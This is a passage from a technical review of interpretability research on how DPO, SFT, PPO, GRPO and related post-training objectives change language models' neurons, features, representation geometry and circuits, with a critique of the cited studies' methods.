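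The weights hardly moved. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. This is a looser test than it sounds, because a vector can change by 14% of its length at right angles to itself and still have a cosine of 0.99. Some of the SFT updates that Qi and colleagues measured were far smaller than that, so an SFT model could pass too. (Lee and colleagues also report an average norm difference below $10^{-5}$, so the real changes were probably much smaller than 14%.)

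The toxic value vectors were still there after DPO, but their neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues attribute this to an offset that DPO adds to the residual stream, which then activates the toxic neurons' keys less strongly. In layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, the offset was similar across prompts. It came from many neurons in earlier layers, most of which had slightly negative activations on these prompts. Training moved their value vectors opposite to the offset, and multiplying these changes by negative activations made them point along it. For example, if a neuron has activation −0.1 and its value vector changes by −0.01 in the offset's direction, the change adds 0.001 in that direction.

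To test whether the DPO model could still produce toxic text, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This shows that DPO left the capability in place. It is weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing those neurons' activations, since amplifying them would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

The design is also somewhat circular. The same probe was used to identify the toxic neurons and to produce the rejected responses, so training against those responses was bound to cause some movement away from the probe's direction.

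### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the account on GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models, using the same preference pairs. Their test is a form of activation patching across two models:

1. Record each neuron's average activation in the DPO model, over the 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt.
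2. Go back to the pretrained model and fix a chosen set of neurons at those averages.
3. Generate text and measure how much of DPO's toxicity reduction appears.

Patching only the toxic neurons leaves the pretrained model far more toxic than the DPO model, so those neurons alone don't explain the reduction. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the GPT-2 numbers don't match theirs.

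| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Their share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The share of the toxicity reduction that toxic neurons explain depends on the method. An earlier version of this work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated it at 31.8% by switching those neurons off. Another, *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, estimated it at 4.9% by measuring projections onto the probe. In every version, the toxic neurons don't explain most of the reduction.

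To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron writes in the toxic direction $w$ before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \big(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}} v_i^{\text{DPO}}\big)\cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

A positive value means the neuron writes less toxicity after DPO than before. Yang and colleagues found positive values for 58.5% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 53.0% in Llama, 51.8% in Gemma and 52.0% in Mistral. The remaining neurons write more.

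A majority this thin can still matter when there are so many neurons. Mistral has about 459,000 of them. If each one shifted by the same amount, a split of 52 to 48 would leave a net reduction worth about 18,000 neurons, whereas fair coin flips would typically leave an imbalance of around 700. (In reality the shifts vary in size and neurons don't move independently, so this only illustrates how small shifts add up.)

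Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that write less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. They report that neurons pointing toward toxicity fire less after DPO and neurons pointing away fire more. This follows from the definition of the groups, because if the value vectors barely change, a neuron that points toward toxicity can write less of it only by firing less.

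Patching all four groups at once copies every helpful change and leaves out every harmful one, so the patched models should be less toxic than their DPO versions. GPT-2 and Mistral were, with toxicity scores of 0.139 and 0.138. Llama and Gemma reached only 0.278 and 0.260, slightly more toxic than their DPO versions, even though those versions also contain the harmful changes. Average MLP activations therefore can't be the whole explanation in those two models. Changes in attention, or changes that differ from prompt to prompt, could plausibly explain the rest.

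The shifts in single neurons look close to random. Yang and colleagues found essentially no correlation (at most 0.004) between how much a neuron's activation changed and how toxic its value vector was. They also replaced the probe in GPT-2 with three toxic directions, roughly for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons contributed less toxicity along one of these directions and more along another, close to the 75% expected if increases and decreases were equally likely and independent across the three directions.

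This makes a fingerprint at the neuron level less likely, because we can infer almost nothing about the training from which way a given neuron moved. The "slightly more than half" figure applies only to one particular probe.

Yang and colleagues also reproduced the effect without any training. They shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction the probe indicated, and toxicity fell at least as low as it did under DPO in all four models. However, the models' output overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia text. Small shifts spread over the network are evidently enough to reduce toxicity, even without the DPO loss.

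### Is DPO the same as adding a vector?

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior without changing its weights. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO acts much like adding such a vector.

The argument starts from a single next-token comparison. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after prompt $x$, and let $e_y$ be the output vector of token $y$. The model computes the score $h\cdot e_y$ for every token and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. That sum is the same for both tokens in the comparison, so it cancels:

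$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x) = h\cdot(e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$$

The gradient of this gap with respect to $h$ is $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$ for every prompt. DPO raises the gap, so it pushes $h$ in that direction.

This is correct, but it doesn't establish one direction shared across examples, because the direction depends on the two tokens. One pair might contrast "sorry" with "sure" and another "Paris" with "London", and the algebra doesn't make those differences parallel. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes this point and adds that for whole responses the identity is exact only where the two responses first diverge. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the hidden states differ and the sums no longer cancel. Training also changes weights throughout the network and can't set $h$ directly, so the actual shift need not follow the gradient with respect to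 $h$.

Nor is the identity specific to DPO. It holds for any language model with this output layer, and IPO's loss depends on the same gap. Even the SFT gradient has a similar form:

$$\nabla_h \log\pi(y\mid x) = e_y - \sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,e_{y'}$$

This is the target token's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. Suppose only two tokens have nonzero probability, $y_w$ with probability $p$ and $y_l$ with probability $1-p$. The SFT gradient for $y_w$ is then $(1-p)(e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$, which points in the same direction as the DPO gradient.

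Raina and colleagues found that DPO shifted LLaMA-2-7B's final hidden state in nearly the same direction across prompts. They trained the model on two public preference datasets and measured the shift on held-out prompts. The cosine similarity between each prompt's shift and the average shift was mostly 0.92 to 0.96. In a singular value decomposition of the shifts, the second singular value was less than a tenth of the first, so one direction dominated. When they subtracted a dataset-averaged steering direction from the DPO model's hidden states, its behavior went most of the way back to the base model's.

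This is decent evidence for a large shared shift in that model. But 8% to 15% of the squared length of a typical change lies in other directions, where any prompt-specific learning would be. The measurement also comes from the final layer, where the effects of all the earlier layers have been added together, so a single direction there is compatible with the thousands of small, opposing changes that Yang and colleagues found. Raina and colleagues' broader conclusion, that DPO teaches models how to behave but not what to believe, goes well beyond this evidence.

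Yang and colleagues' baselines offer a rough check from different models. Subtracting a single vector, the toxicity probe, from the final layer achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Subtracting more of it lowered toxicity further, but toxicity stayed above the DPO level in all four models and the text got worse. This vector came from a classifier, and the average shift that DPO itself produces might do better.

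A rival account is that DPO acts on several directions at once. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) analyzes DPO's first gradient step mathematically and interprets it as a noisy removal of a toxic subspace from the weights. The paper's editing method estimates this subspace from the differences between activations on the preferred and rejected texts in each pair. It ignores the largest component of these differences, which mostly reflects what all the text has in common, and removes the next few from the weights. However, the analysis covers only the first of many training steps.

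Most later work tests whether a steering vector can achieve the same effects as DPO, not whether DPO itself works like a steering vector. *YaPO* (2026) describes a method called BiPO, which freezes the weights and trains only a steering vector with a DPO-style loss. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) trains vectors for refusal at the same layer with two losses, one that imitates example responses, as SFT does, and one based on preferences. Because training in these setups can only produce a vector, the results can't show what DPO does when it can change every weight.

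*MetaSteer* comes closer to a test. Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, with preference data that covered many different concepts. For each concept, they compared the average shift in activations with a standard steering vector for that concept. How well the two agreed varied from concept to concept. (As they note, a poor match rules out only that particular vector, not every fixed direction.)

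Their training data named a different concept in each prompt, so no single vector could have fit all of it. The toxicity pairs train more or less one distinction. From these two results, I think the number of directions depends largely on the data, but nobody seems to have varied the data while holding everything else fixed.

### Would other objectives do the same?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the pattern might be specific to preference training because of the KL penalty. They conjecture that the penalty discourages large changes to any one weight and so spreads small changes across all the layers. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and they cite experiments by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced localized changes in late layers. If that contrast held up, it would be a fingerprint of preference training.

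So far it rests on a comparison between different tasks and different models. Learning rate and training length also limit how far weights move under any loss, as the sparsity results showed. The DPO runs in Yang and colleagues' study used a separately tuned KL weight as well as $\beta$, so the spread may not come from the standard DPO loss. They say that SFT and RLHF might well produce the same four groups of neurons, but they did not test this.

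The obvious experiment is to train the same models on the same data with SFT and PPO, then repeat the patching. These pairs would be a poor test of SFT, because the preferred responses are GPT-2's own most likely continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and imitating them would teach it very little about avoiding toxicity. A fair SFT run would need clean responses to prompts that usually provoke toxic ones, and DPO would have to use the same responses as its preferred ones. PPO could use a toxicity classifier as its reward. Without runs like these, the many small shifts that mostly cancel could just as easily be an effect of any light fine-tuning.

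## Do the objectives alter internal features in different ways?

The toxicity experiments used only DPO, so they can't show whether another objective would have changed the same features differently. In the broadest comparison of this kind, Sinha and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B with PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, using rank-16 LoRA adapters and one pass through UltraFeedback. The starting models were already instruction-tuned and separated good answers from bad ones fairly well, so the experiment measures what each objective adds to earlier post-training.

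The paper concludes that the objectives have distinct signatures. Its probe results give this some support, but its sparse autoencoder and crosscoder results mostly don't.

### How well can a probe pick out the preferred answer?

For each of 10,000 preference pairs, Sinha and colleagues ran both answers through the model and recorded the residual stream at the final token, giving $a_w$ for the preferred answer and $a_l$ for the rejected one. At every layer they fitted a weight vector $u$ to predict which answer was preferred:

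$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(u\cdot(a_w - a_l)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $u\cdot a$, so the probe is in effect a small linear reward model on the network's activations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% (19) | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) |
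| KTO | 92.2% (22) | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) |
| GRPO | 81.8% (19) | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) |
| PPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) |
| SimPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) |
| DPO | 76.7% (18) | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9% (18) | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) |

KTO and GRPO raised the accuracy of decoding preferences by 5 to 16 percentage points in all three models. PPO and SimPO changed it by at most 0.3 points. DPO and ORPO lowered it by 4 to 6 points on Llama and Qwen but not on SmolLM3, where the accuracies for four of the six objectives were within 0.3 points of each other.

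With 10,000 pairs, the error margin from the choice of pairs is only about 0.7 points, so the larger differences aren't sampling noise of that kind. But Sinha and colleagues report no reruns to compare them with. (They did use three random seeds for some sparse autoencoders, but that measures variation in the tool.)

The probe scores may also be too high overall. The researchers entered each difference twice, once as $a_w - a_l$ and once with the sign reversed, and tested the probe by five-fold cross-validation. The two copies carry the same information, but the paper doesn't mention keeping them in the same fold. If they were split across folds, the probe was tested on pairs it was trained on, and with thousands of dimensions it could have memorized many of them.

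### Which differences could come from the objective?

Sinha and colleagues didn't match the learning rates or the data across objectives. DPO, SimPO and KTO used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, GRPO used $10^{-6}$, PPO $3\times10^{-6}$ and ORPO $5\times10^{-6}$. The differences in data affected the measurement as well as the training, because they probed each model on pairs from its own objective's version of UltraFeedback.

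This is a serious problem for KTO, which has the largest effect and is the only objective with its own version of the data. The paper doesn't explain how the single answers in that version became pairs. If the two answers in a pair came from different prompts, the probe could use differences between the prompts. An accuracy of 97% is also surprisingly high for preference labels, which are partly a matter of taste. Probing the starting models on KTO's version of the data would be an easy control, since it needs no new training. If they also scored above 90%, the 97% accuracy would not be evidence of a KTO signature.

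GRPO's result is harder to dismiss this way, since PPO used the same version of the data and stayed at the starting accuracy. The learning rate doesn't explain the gap either, because PPO's was three times as high. But PPO had a KL penalty and GRPO had none. GRPO's reward was also apparently custom-made, since its settings list a length penalty and separate weights for chosen and rejected answers. The rise in accuracy could come from that reward rather than from how GRPO compares answers within a group.

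DPO and SimPO are the closest to a controlled comparison. Both used the same version of the data, learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings, though SimPO allowed longer sequences. DPO ended about 4 points below SimPO on Llama and Qwen and level with it on SmolLM3. This difference is probably the best evidence in the study that the loss itself matters, and the comparison would be worth repeating with several seeds.

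SimPO's effect on the models is unclear. On Llama, the length of the probe's weight vector was 24.86 before training, 24.75 after SimPO and 24.77 after PPO, and the best layer stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as the two objectives preserving the model's geometry. An equally good explanation is that these runs barely changed the models. Measuring how much the models' weights changed would help to tell which is right.

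Their explanations for the groups don't fit their setup very well. They attribute KTO's result to a setting that penalizes bad answers more than it rewards good ones, but they gave both kinds a weight of 1. They also group SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the policy iteratively, in contrast to DPO, but SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, as DPO does.

### Is the ORPO signature a sign of damage?

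ORPO lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12, while the other five objectives left it between 6.23 and 6.62. ORPO also damaged Qwen, though less severely. It did no unusual harm to SmolLM3, which scored 4.84 before training, 4.70 after ORPO, and between 4.59 and 4.94 after the other objectives.

ORPO also lowered probe accuracy on the two models it damaged and left it unchanged on SmolLM3. A model that no longer writes sensible answers may well also be worse at representing which answers are good, whatever loss caused the damage. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which could be why it did so much harm. The study has no plain SFT run, so it can't separate the effects of the SFT and odds-ratio parts of ORPO's loss.

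DPO lowered the probe accuracy on Llama and Qwen by about as much as ORPO did, but both models' MT-Bench scores rose slightly after DPO, so damage to the models doesn't explain this drop.

### Features and depth

Sinha and colleagues next trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They report that KTO and ORPO concentrate preference information in a few very active features, because the total feature strength (the sum of all feature activations, called L1) was up to four times as high in those models. The numbers for Qwen suggest a simpler explanation:

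| Qwen3-4B model | Layer measured | Total feature strength |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20 | 301 |
| SimPO | 21 | 311 |
| DPO | 22 | 362 |
| ORPO | 22 | 397 |
| Before training | 24 | 573 |
| KTO | 24 | 600 |

The strength rises with the layer, and the KTO model is close to the untrained model at the same depth. Llama shows the same thing. The baseline, DPO, GRPO and SimPO measurements come from layers 11 to 13 and range from 39 to 48, while those for KTO and ORPO come from layers 24 and 25 and are 159 and 170. Activations in these models evidently get larger with depth, so the apparent signature mostly reflects where the researchers looked. (Some layers in this table differ from the best probe layers above, although the paper describes them as the same.)

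They also followed one "anchor" feature per model family. To choose it, they trained an autoencoder on the starting model and took the feature with the highest average activation, after excluding template tokens and other generic positions. When they applied the same autoencoder to the trained models, the anchor still had the highest average activation in every one.

ORPO weakened the anchor in Llama and Qwen, both at the layer the autoencoder was trained on and at the best probe layer. The paper reports a 400% drop for Qwen, but a quantity that can't go below zero can't drop by more than 100%, so the figure may mean a fourfold drop. In SmolLM3, ORPO left the anchor about as strong as before, so again the effect appears only in the damaged models. KTO made the anchor's activation more variable.

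These readings are fragile, since GRPO's measured effect on SmolLM3 changes direction between layers. After GRPO, the anchor was stronger at layer 19, where the autoencoder was trained, but weaker at layer 17. The layer-19 result is more trustworthy because an autoencoder trained on one layer may not work on another.

Some of the listed autoencoder settings can't be right. The dictionary is listed as having 4,096 features, but the three anchor features are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 would take 98 steps, fewer than the 100 listed for warming up the learning rate.

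### Shared, rotated and weakened features

To compare each trained model with its starting model directly, Sinha and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to every pair. They sorted its features by relative length:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^{\text{trained}}\|}{\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{trained}}\|}$$

Values near 0.5 again mark shared features, and values near 0 or 1 mark exclusive ones. The shared features were divided into those that training preserved, amplified, attenuated or rotated, with rotation measured by the angle between the two directions.

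Under every objective, the original and trained models shared most features, and KTO and ORPO models shared the most. DPO rotated more of the shared features, and ORPO attenuated many of them. Sinha and colleagues argue that these changes explain why preferences became harder to decode under the two objectives. Qwen had more features exclusive to the trained model than the other families, and SmolLM3 kept the original features best.

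The cutoffs make these classes hard to trust. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, a feature counted as exclusive to the trained model if $\rho$ was above 0.5. A feature only 1% longer in the trained model has a $\rho$ of about 0.502, so it would count as exclusive even though both models clearly have it. For ORPO on Llama, the cutoff was 0.78, so a feature had to be about 3.6 times as long in the trained model to count as exclusive. That higher cutoff alone could explain ORPO's high share of common features on Llama. In the other 17 crosscoders, the upper limit for unchanged shared features is below the lower limit, so it isn't clear how the researchers separated amplified features from attenuated ones.

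There are other problems with the fit:

- Between 94% and 97% of the features in each crosscoder never fired. The paper doesn't make clear whether the class percentages include them.
- Four of the six Llama crosscoders missed the researchers' own standard, which was to explain at least 75% of the variance in both models.
- The paper describes the activations as coming from the final token of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so activations there can't depend on the answer. If the description is accurate, the crosscoders never saw the preferred or rejected answers at all.

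Rotation also doesn't explain the drop in probe accuracy. The researchers fitted a new probe to each model, and a new probe can learn a feature's new direction, so rotating all the activations together wouldn't change the accuracy. Weakening every feature equally wouldn't change what a linear probe can separate either, since larger probe weights would compensate. Preferences become harder to decode only if the relevant differences shrink relative to everything else in the activations. Neither the angle nor the length of a feature measures that change.

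The whole analysis is also correlational, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't patch or remove any of these features, so they haven't shown that the differences affect the models' answers.

### SFT against reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared fewer objectives but started from pretrained models. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 math problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO. They then fitted crosscoders to a middle layer, using a mixture of general text and reasoning examples.

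Most features had similar lengths in the pretrained and trained models. SFT led to a long tail of features nearly exclusive to the SFT model and some found only in the pretrained model. GRPO led to far fewer of either kind. A crosscoder fitted to all three models at once gave the same result, as did repeating the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

GRPO improved the model's math slightly more than SFT did, despite making smaller changes. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with GRPO. But its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT and only to 76.1% after GRPO. As with ORPO, some of the SFT features may reflect damage to the model.

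Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method on the grounds that both runs used identical data, but only the problems were the same. SFT used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while GRPO used the model's own attempts. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times as high ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). Running SFT on the model's own correct solutions, at the lower learning rate, would test the effect of the objective much better.

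The crosscoders may also exaggerate the gap. Shi and colleagues used the original sparsity penalty, which can make a feature look exclusive to one model when training has only strengthened it. A recipe that changes feature strengths more will produce more of these false positives. Also, half of the crosscoder's training text was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which resemble the solutions the SFT model learned to copy.

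The basic finding agrees with the feature graphs that Chen and colleagues built, where SFT stood out from its reruns and GRPO didn't. They also suggest that their SFT signature may be a trace of the training data's subject matter. Earlier work that they cite found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations on unrelated text enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely removed the effect. Chen and colleagues' function-calling examples are narrow in this sense, and so are Shi and colleagues' math solutions.

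### Do the features settle early or keep changing?

Shi and colleagues also report a difference in timing between SFT and GRPO. They saved five checkpoints during each run, fitted a crosscoder to each one, and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The SFT lists shared many features from early on, while the GRPO lists shared almost none until near the end of training. The researchers interpret this low overlap as a continuing search for useful features.

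This is weak evidence because the same feature can have different numbers in separately trained crosscoders, as Shi and colleagues point out when they introduce the three-model version. Also, since GRPO produced few exclusive features, many of its top 50 may have been only slightly more specific than the features ranked below them. If so, small fluctuations would be enough to replace most of the list.

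*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, 2026) avoids the numbering problem by training one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from the pretrained model and all the reinforcement learning checkpoints together, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout. Adding these features to the pretrained model recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly made better use of what the model could already do. However, Du didn't compare reinforcement learning with another objective, and small shifts also reproduced much of DPO's effect on toxicity.

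Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on questions that the pretrained model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active after GRPO on all five general question sets. Switching these features off made the GRPO models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them in the pretrained models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

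The GRPO models start at 100% on these questions and the pretrained models at 0% by construction, so any disturbance can only move the scores in the expected directions. Random guessing among four options would fix 25% of the questions. Six of the ten gains are larger than that, so the features probably do something useful. But on PIQA, a further test with two options per question, amplification fixed only 28% and 33%, while random guessing would fix 50%. A comparison with randomly chosen features is still needed, as is a matching SFT experiment to show that the useful features are specific to reinforcement learning.

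### Does the number of dimensions in use go up or down?

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If there are only two directions and one has 90% of the variance, the effective rank is about 1.4.

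In the last layer of Tulu 3.1, which went through the same three stages as Tulu 3, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during reinforcement learning. DPO therefore resembles SFT on this measure, although its weight statistics were closer to those of reinforcement learning. The direction of the change in rank is also a more promising way to distinguish objectives than the number of changed features, because a low learning rate can shrink a change but wouldn't normally reverse its sign.

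Li and colleagues suggest that DPO raises the rank because it separates preferred answers from rejected ones, much as contrastive training separates matching from non-matching images. That can't fully explain the increase, since SFT also raises the rank and has no rejected answers. The differences between stages could instead come from the data. Reinforcement learning used a narrower range of tasks than the earlier stages, and training on narrow tasks might compress the activations under any loss. With one run of each stage, always in the same order, the effect of the objective can't be separated from that of the data. Running SFT on correct answers to the reinforcement learning tasks, from the same DPO checkpoint, would help to separate them.

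### The missing comparison with IPO

No published comparison of internal features seems to include IPO, although DPO and IPO would be the best pair for isolating the effect of a loss function. Comparing several checkpoints from a few seeds of each would show whether their features start out nearly the same and then diverge, as the theory predicts.

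## Do the objectives change which components do the work?

Some researchers compare the circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce a model's answers, rather than the features in its activations. They do this because two models could share the same features and still rely on different components.

To find a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each node can affect any node in a later layer through the residual stream, and each of these links is an edge. The circuit is the set of nodes and edges that matter most for a given behavior.

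Three studies have compared circuits after different kinds of post-training, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO strengthen connections across the network, while DPO mostly doesn't. A study of science questions found that SFT replaces many attention heads that reinforcement learning keeps. The third study found nearly the same important heads after GRPO, SFT and DPO.

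### Edge attribution patching

Activation patching can measure an edge directly, by replacing what one component sends to another with its value on a corrupted prompt. But each edge needs its own run, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has more than 500,000 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once:

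$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $e$ is the vector passed along the edge, which differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is a measure of the output, such as the loss. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes with $e$. If $e$ is a single number that falls from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change in $L$ is −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges, and those with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

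The estimate assumes that $L$ changes linearly, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and real patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). One reason is that a fully active neuron can have a gradient near zero even when the output depends on it (*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, 2026). A later version, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which applies attribution patching to refusal, warns that a component's score can even have the opposite sign to its real effect.

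The circuits found can also vary when the model doesn't change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that EAP-IG can find a different circuit after a new draw of prompts from the same dataset. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for singular and plural verb agreement had almost no edges in common between two groups of differently worded sentence templates.

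The choice of circuit-finding method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the overlap between circuits the same way Chen and colleagues did for feature graphs. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while those found by EAP-IG and another method for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

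### Do PPO and GRPO strengthen more connections than DPO?

Zhang and colleagues applied EAP to four public SFT models with about 7 billion parameters and to a further-trained version of each. Their graph treats all the attention heads in a layer as one node, and their scores estimate the effect of removing an edge's contribution entirely. They scored each model on its own solutions to math problems, and used only problems that both models in a pair solved correctly with solutions of similar length.

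They summarized the scores in three ways. "Activation intensity" is the average absolute edge score. "Information complexity" is the entropy of the distribution of edge strengths. Kurtosis is high when a few edges have far more extreme scores than the rest. The table gives these measures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, before and after the further training. The measures cover each solution only up to half the average length.

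| Starting model and further training | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

GRPO raised the intensity by 13% and PPO by 20%, while DPO left it about the same. The fourth pair, a distilled Qwen model with further GRPO training, ran out of GPU memory at this length. On shorter passages, it changed in the same directions as the other GRPO pair. DPO lowered the kurtosis in every comparison, so it resembled the online methods on one of the three measures. Its effect on entropy was inconsistent, with decreases on the longer passages of College Math, another test set.

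(Entropies this low mean that nearly all the edges fall into one bin of the histogram. The entropy therefore depends mostly on the few strongest edges, as kurtosis does, and the two measures probably aren't independent evidence.)

The main problem is that the only DPO model comes from a different family than the PPO model and the first GRPO model, so the objective and the family change together. The distilled Qwen pair helps a little, since it also descends from Qwen2.5 and still showed the GRPO pattern, but it had a different starting checkpoint and training data. The iterative DPO training also refreshed its preference pairs from time to time, so it isn't a clean example of training on a fixed dataset. There was one model per recipe and no reruns.

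It's also unclear what a higher intensity means. The score multiplies an activation by a gradient, and the gradient shrinks when the model is confident about the token it wrote. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, for example, the Mistral SFT model's intensity was about 700 times lower over the first 3% of an average solution than over the first 10%, presumably because its solutions nearly always open the same way. Training that changes a model's confidence could therefore change the intensity without opening any new pathways.

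Better math performance does not seem to require a higher intensity either. DPO raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on MATH from 75.7% to 82.6%, slightly more than the 6.4 points that GRPO added to DeepSeek-Math. But DPO lowered the intensity by 4% on the longest MATH passages that fit in memory.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the internal changes cause the gains, based on an experiment with sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. At a temperature of 0.6, accuracy reached 51.2% and the internal measures changed strongly. At 1.0, accuracy stalled at around 36.5% and the measures changed less. But temperature affects the whole training process, so the internal changes could just as easily be a side effect of successful learning. The result is also hard to reconcile with their explanation that varied samples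 make the internal pathways more varied, since the higher temperature produced more varied samples but smaller changes in the internal measures.

### Does reinforcement learning keep more of the original circuit?

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined which attention heads belong to a circuit rather than how strong its edges are. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The model learned the new task faster with SFT but lost more of its earlier abilities.

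To find the circuits, they learned a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each attention head $h$:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

The two activations come from different prompts in the same model, where the source prompt might, for example, ask about a different molecule. The method searches for a small set of heads whose source activations are enough to produce the source prompt's answer, gradually pushing each $m_h$ to 0 or 1. The heads that end at 1 form the circuit. Before training, the circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads.

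A circuit that contains half of the model will overlap heavily with almost any other circuit of that size. The last column gives the overlap expected if each trained model's heads were a random selection:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| SFT, then Dr.GRPO | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The method for finding circuits is probably noisy. SFT's overlap is only 6 points above chance, which would otherwise mean that SFT replaced the circuit almost completely. Running the method twice on the untrained model would measure this noise. If those two circuits shared only 70% of their heads, Dr.GRPO's 68% would mean that almost nothing had changed. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report this control or any training reruns, and they tested only one model.

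The result is harder to interpret because it is unclear which model the reinforcement learning started from. The paper describes Dr.GRPO as a refinement of the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If the SFT model had kept 52% of the original heads, Dr.GRPO must have restored some of the lost ones. However, the paper's plot of retention during training starts both runs at 100%, as if each had begun from the original model. The plot also ends at different values, 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for reinforcement learning.

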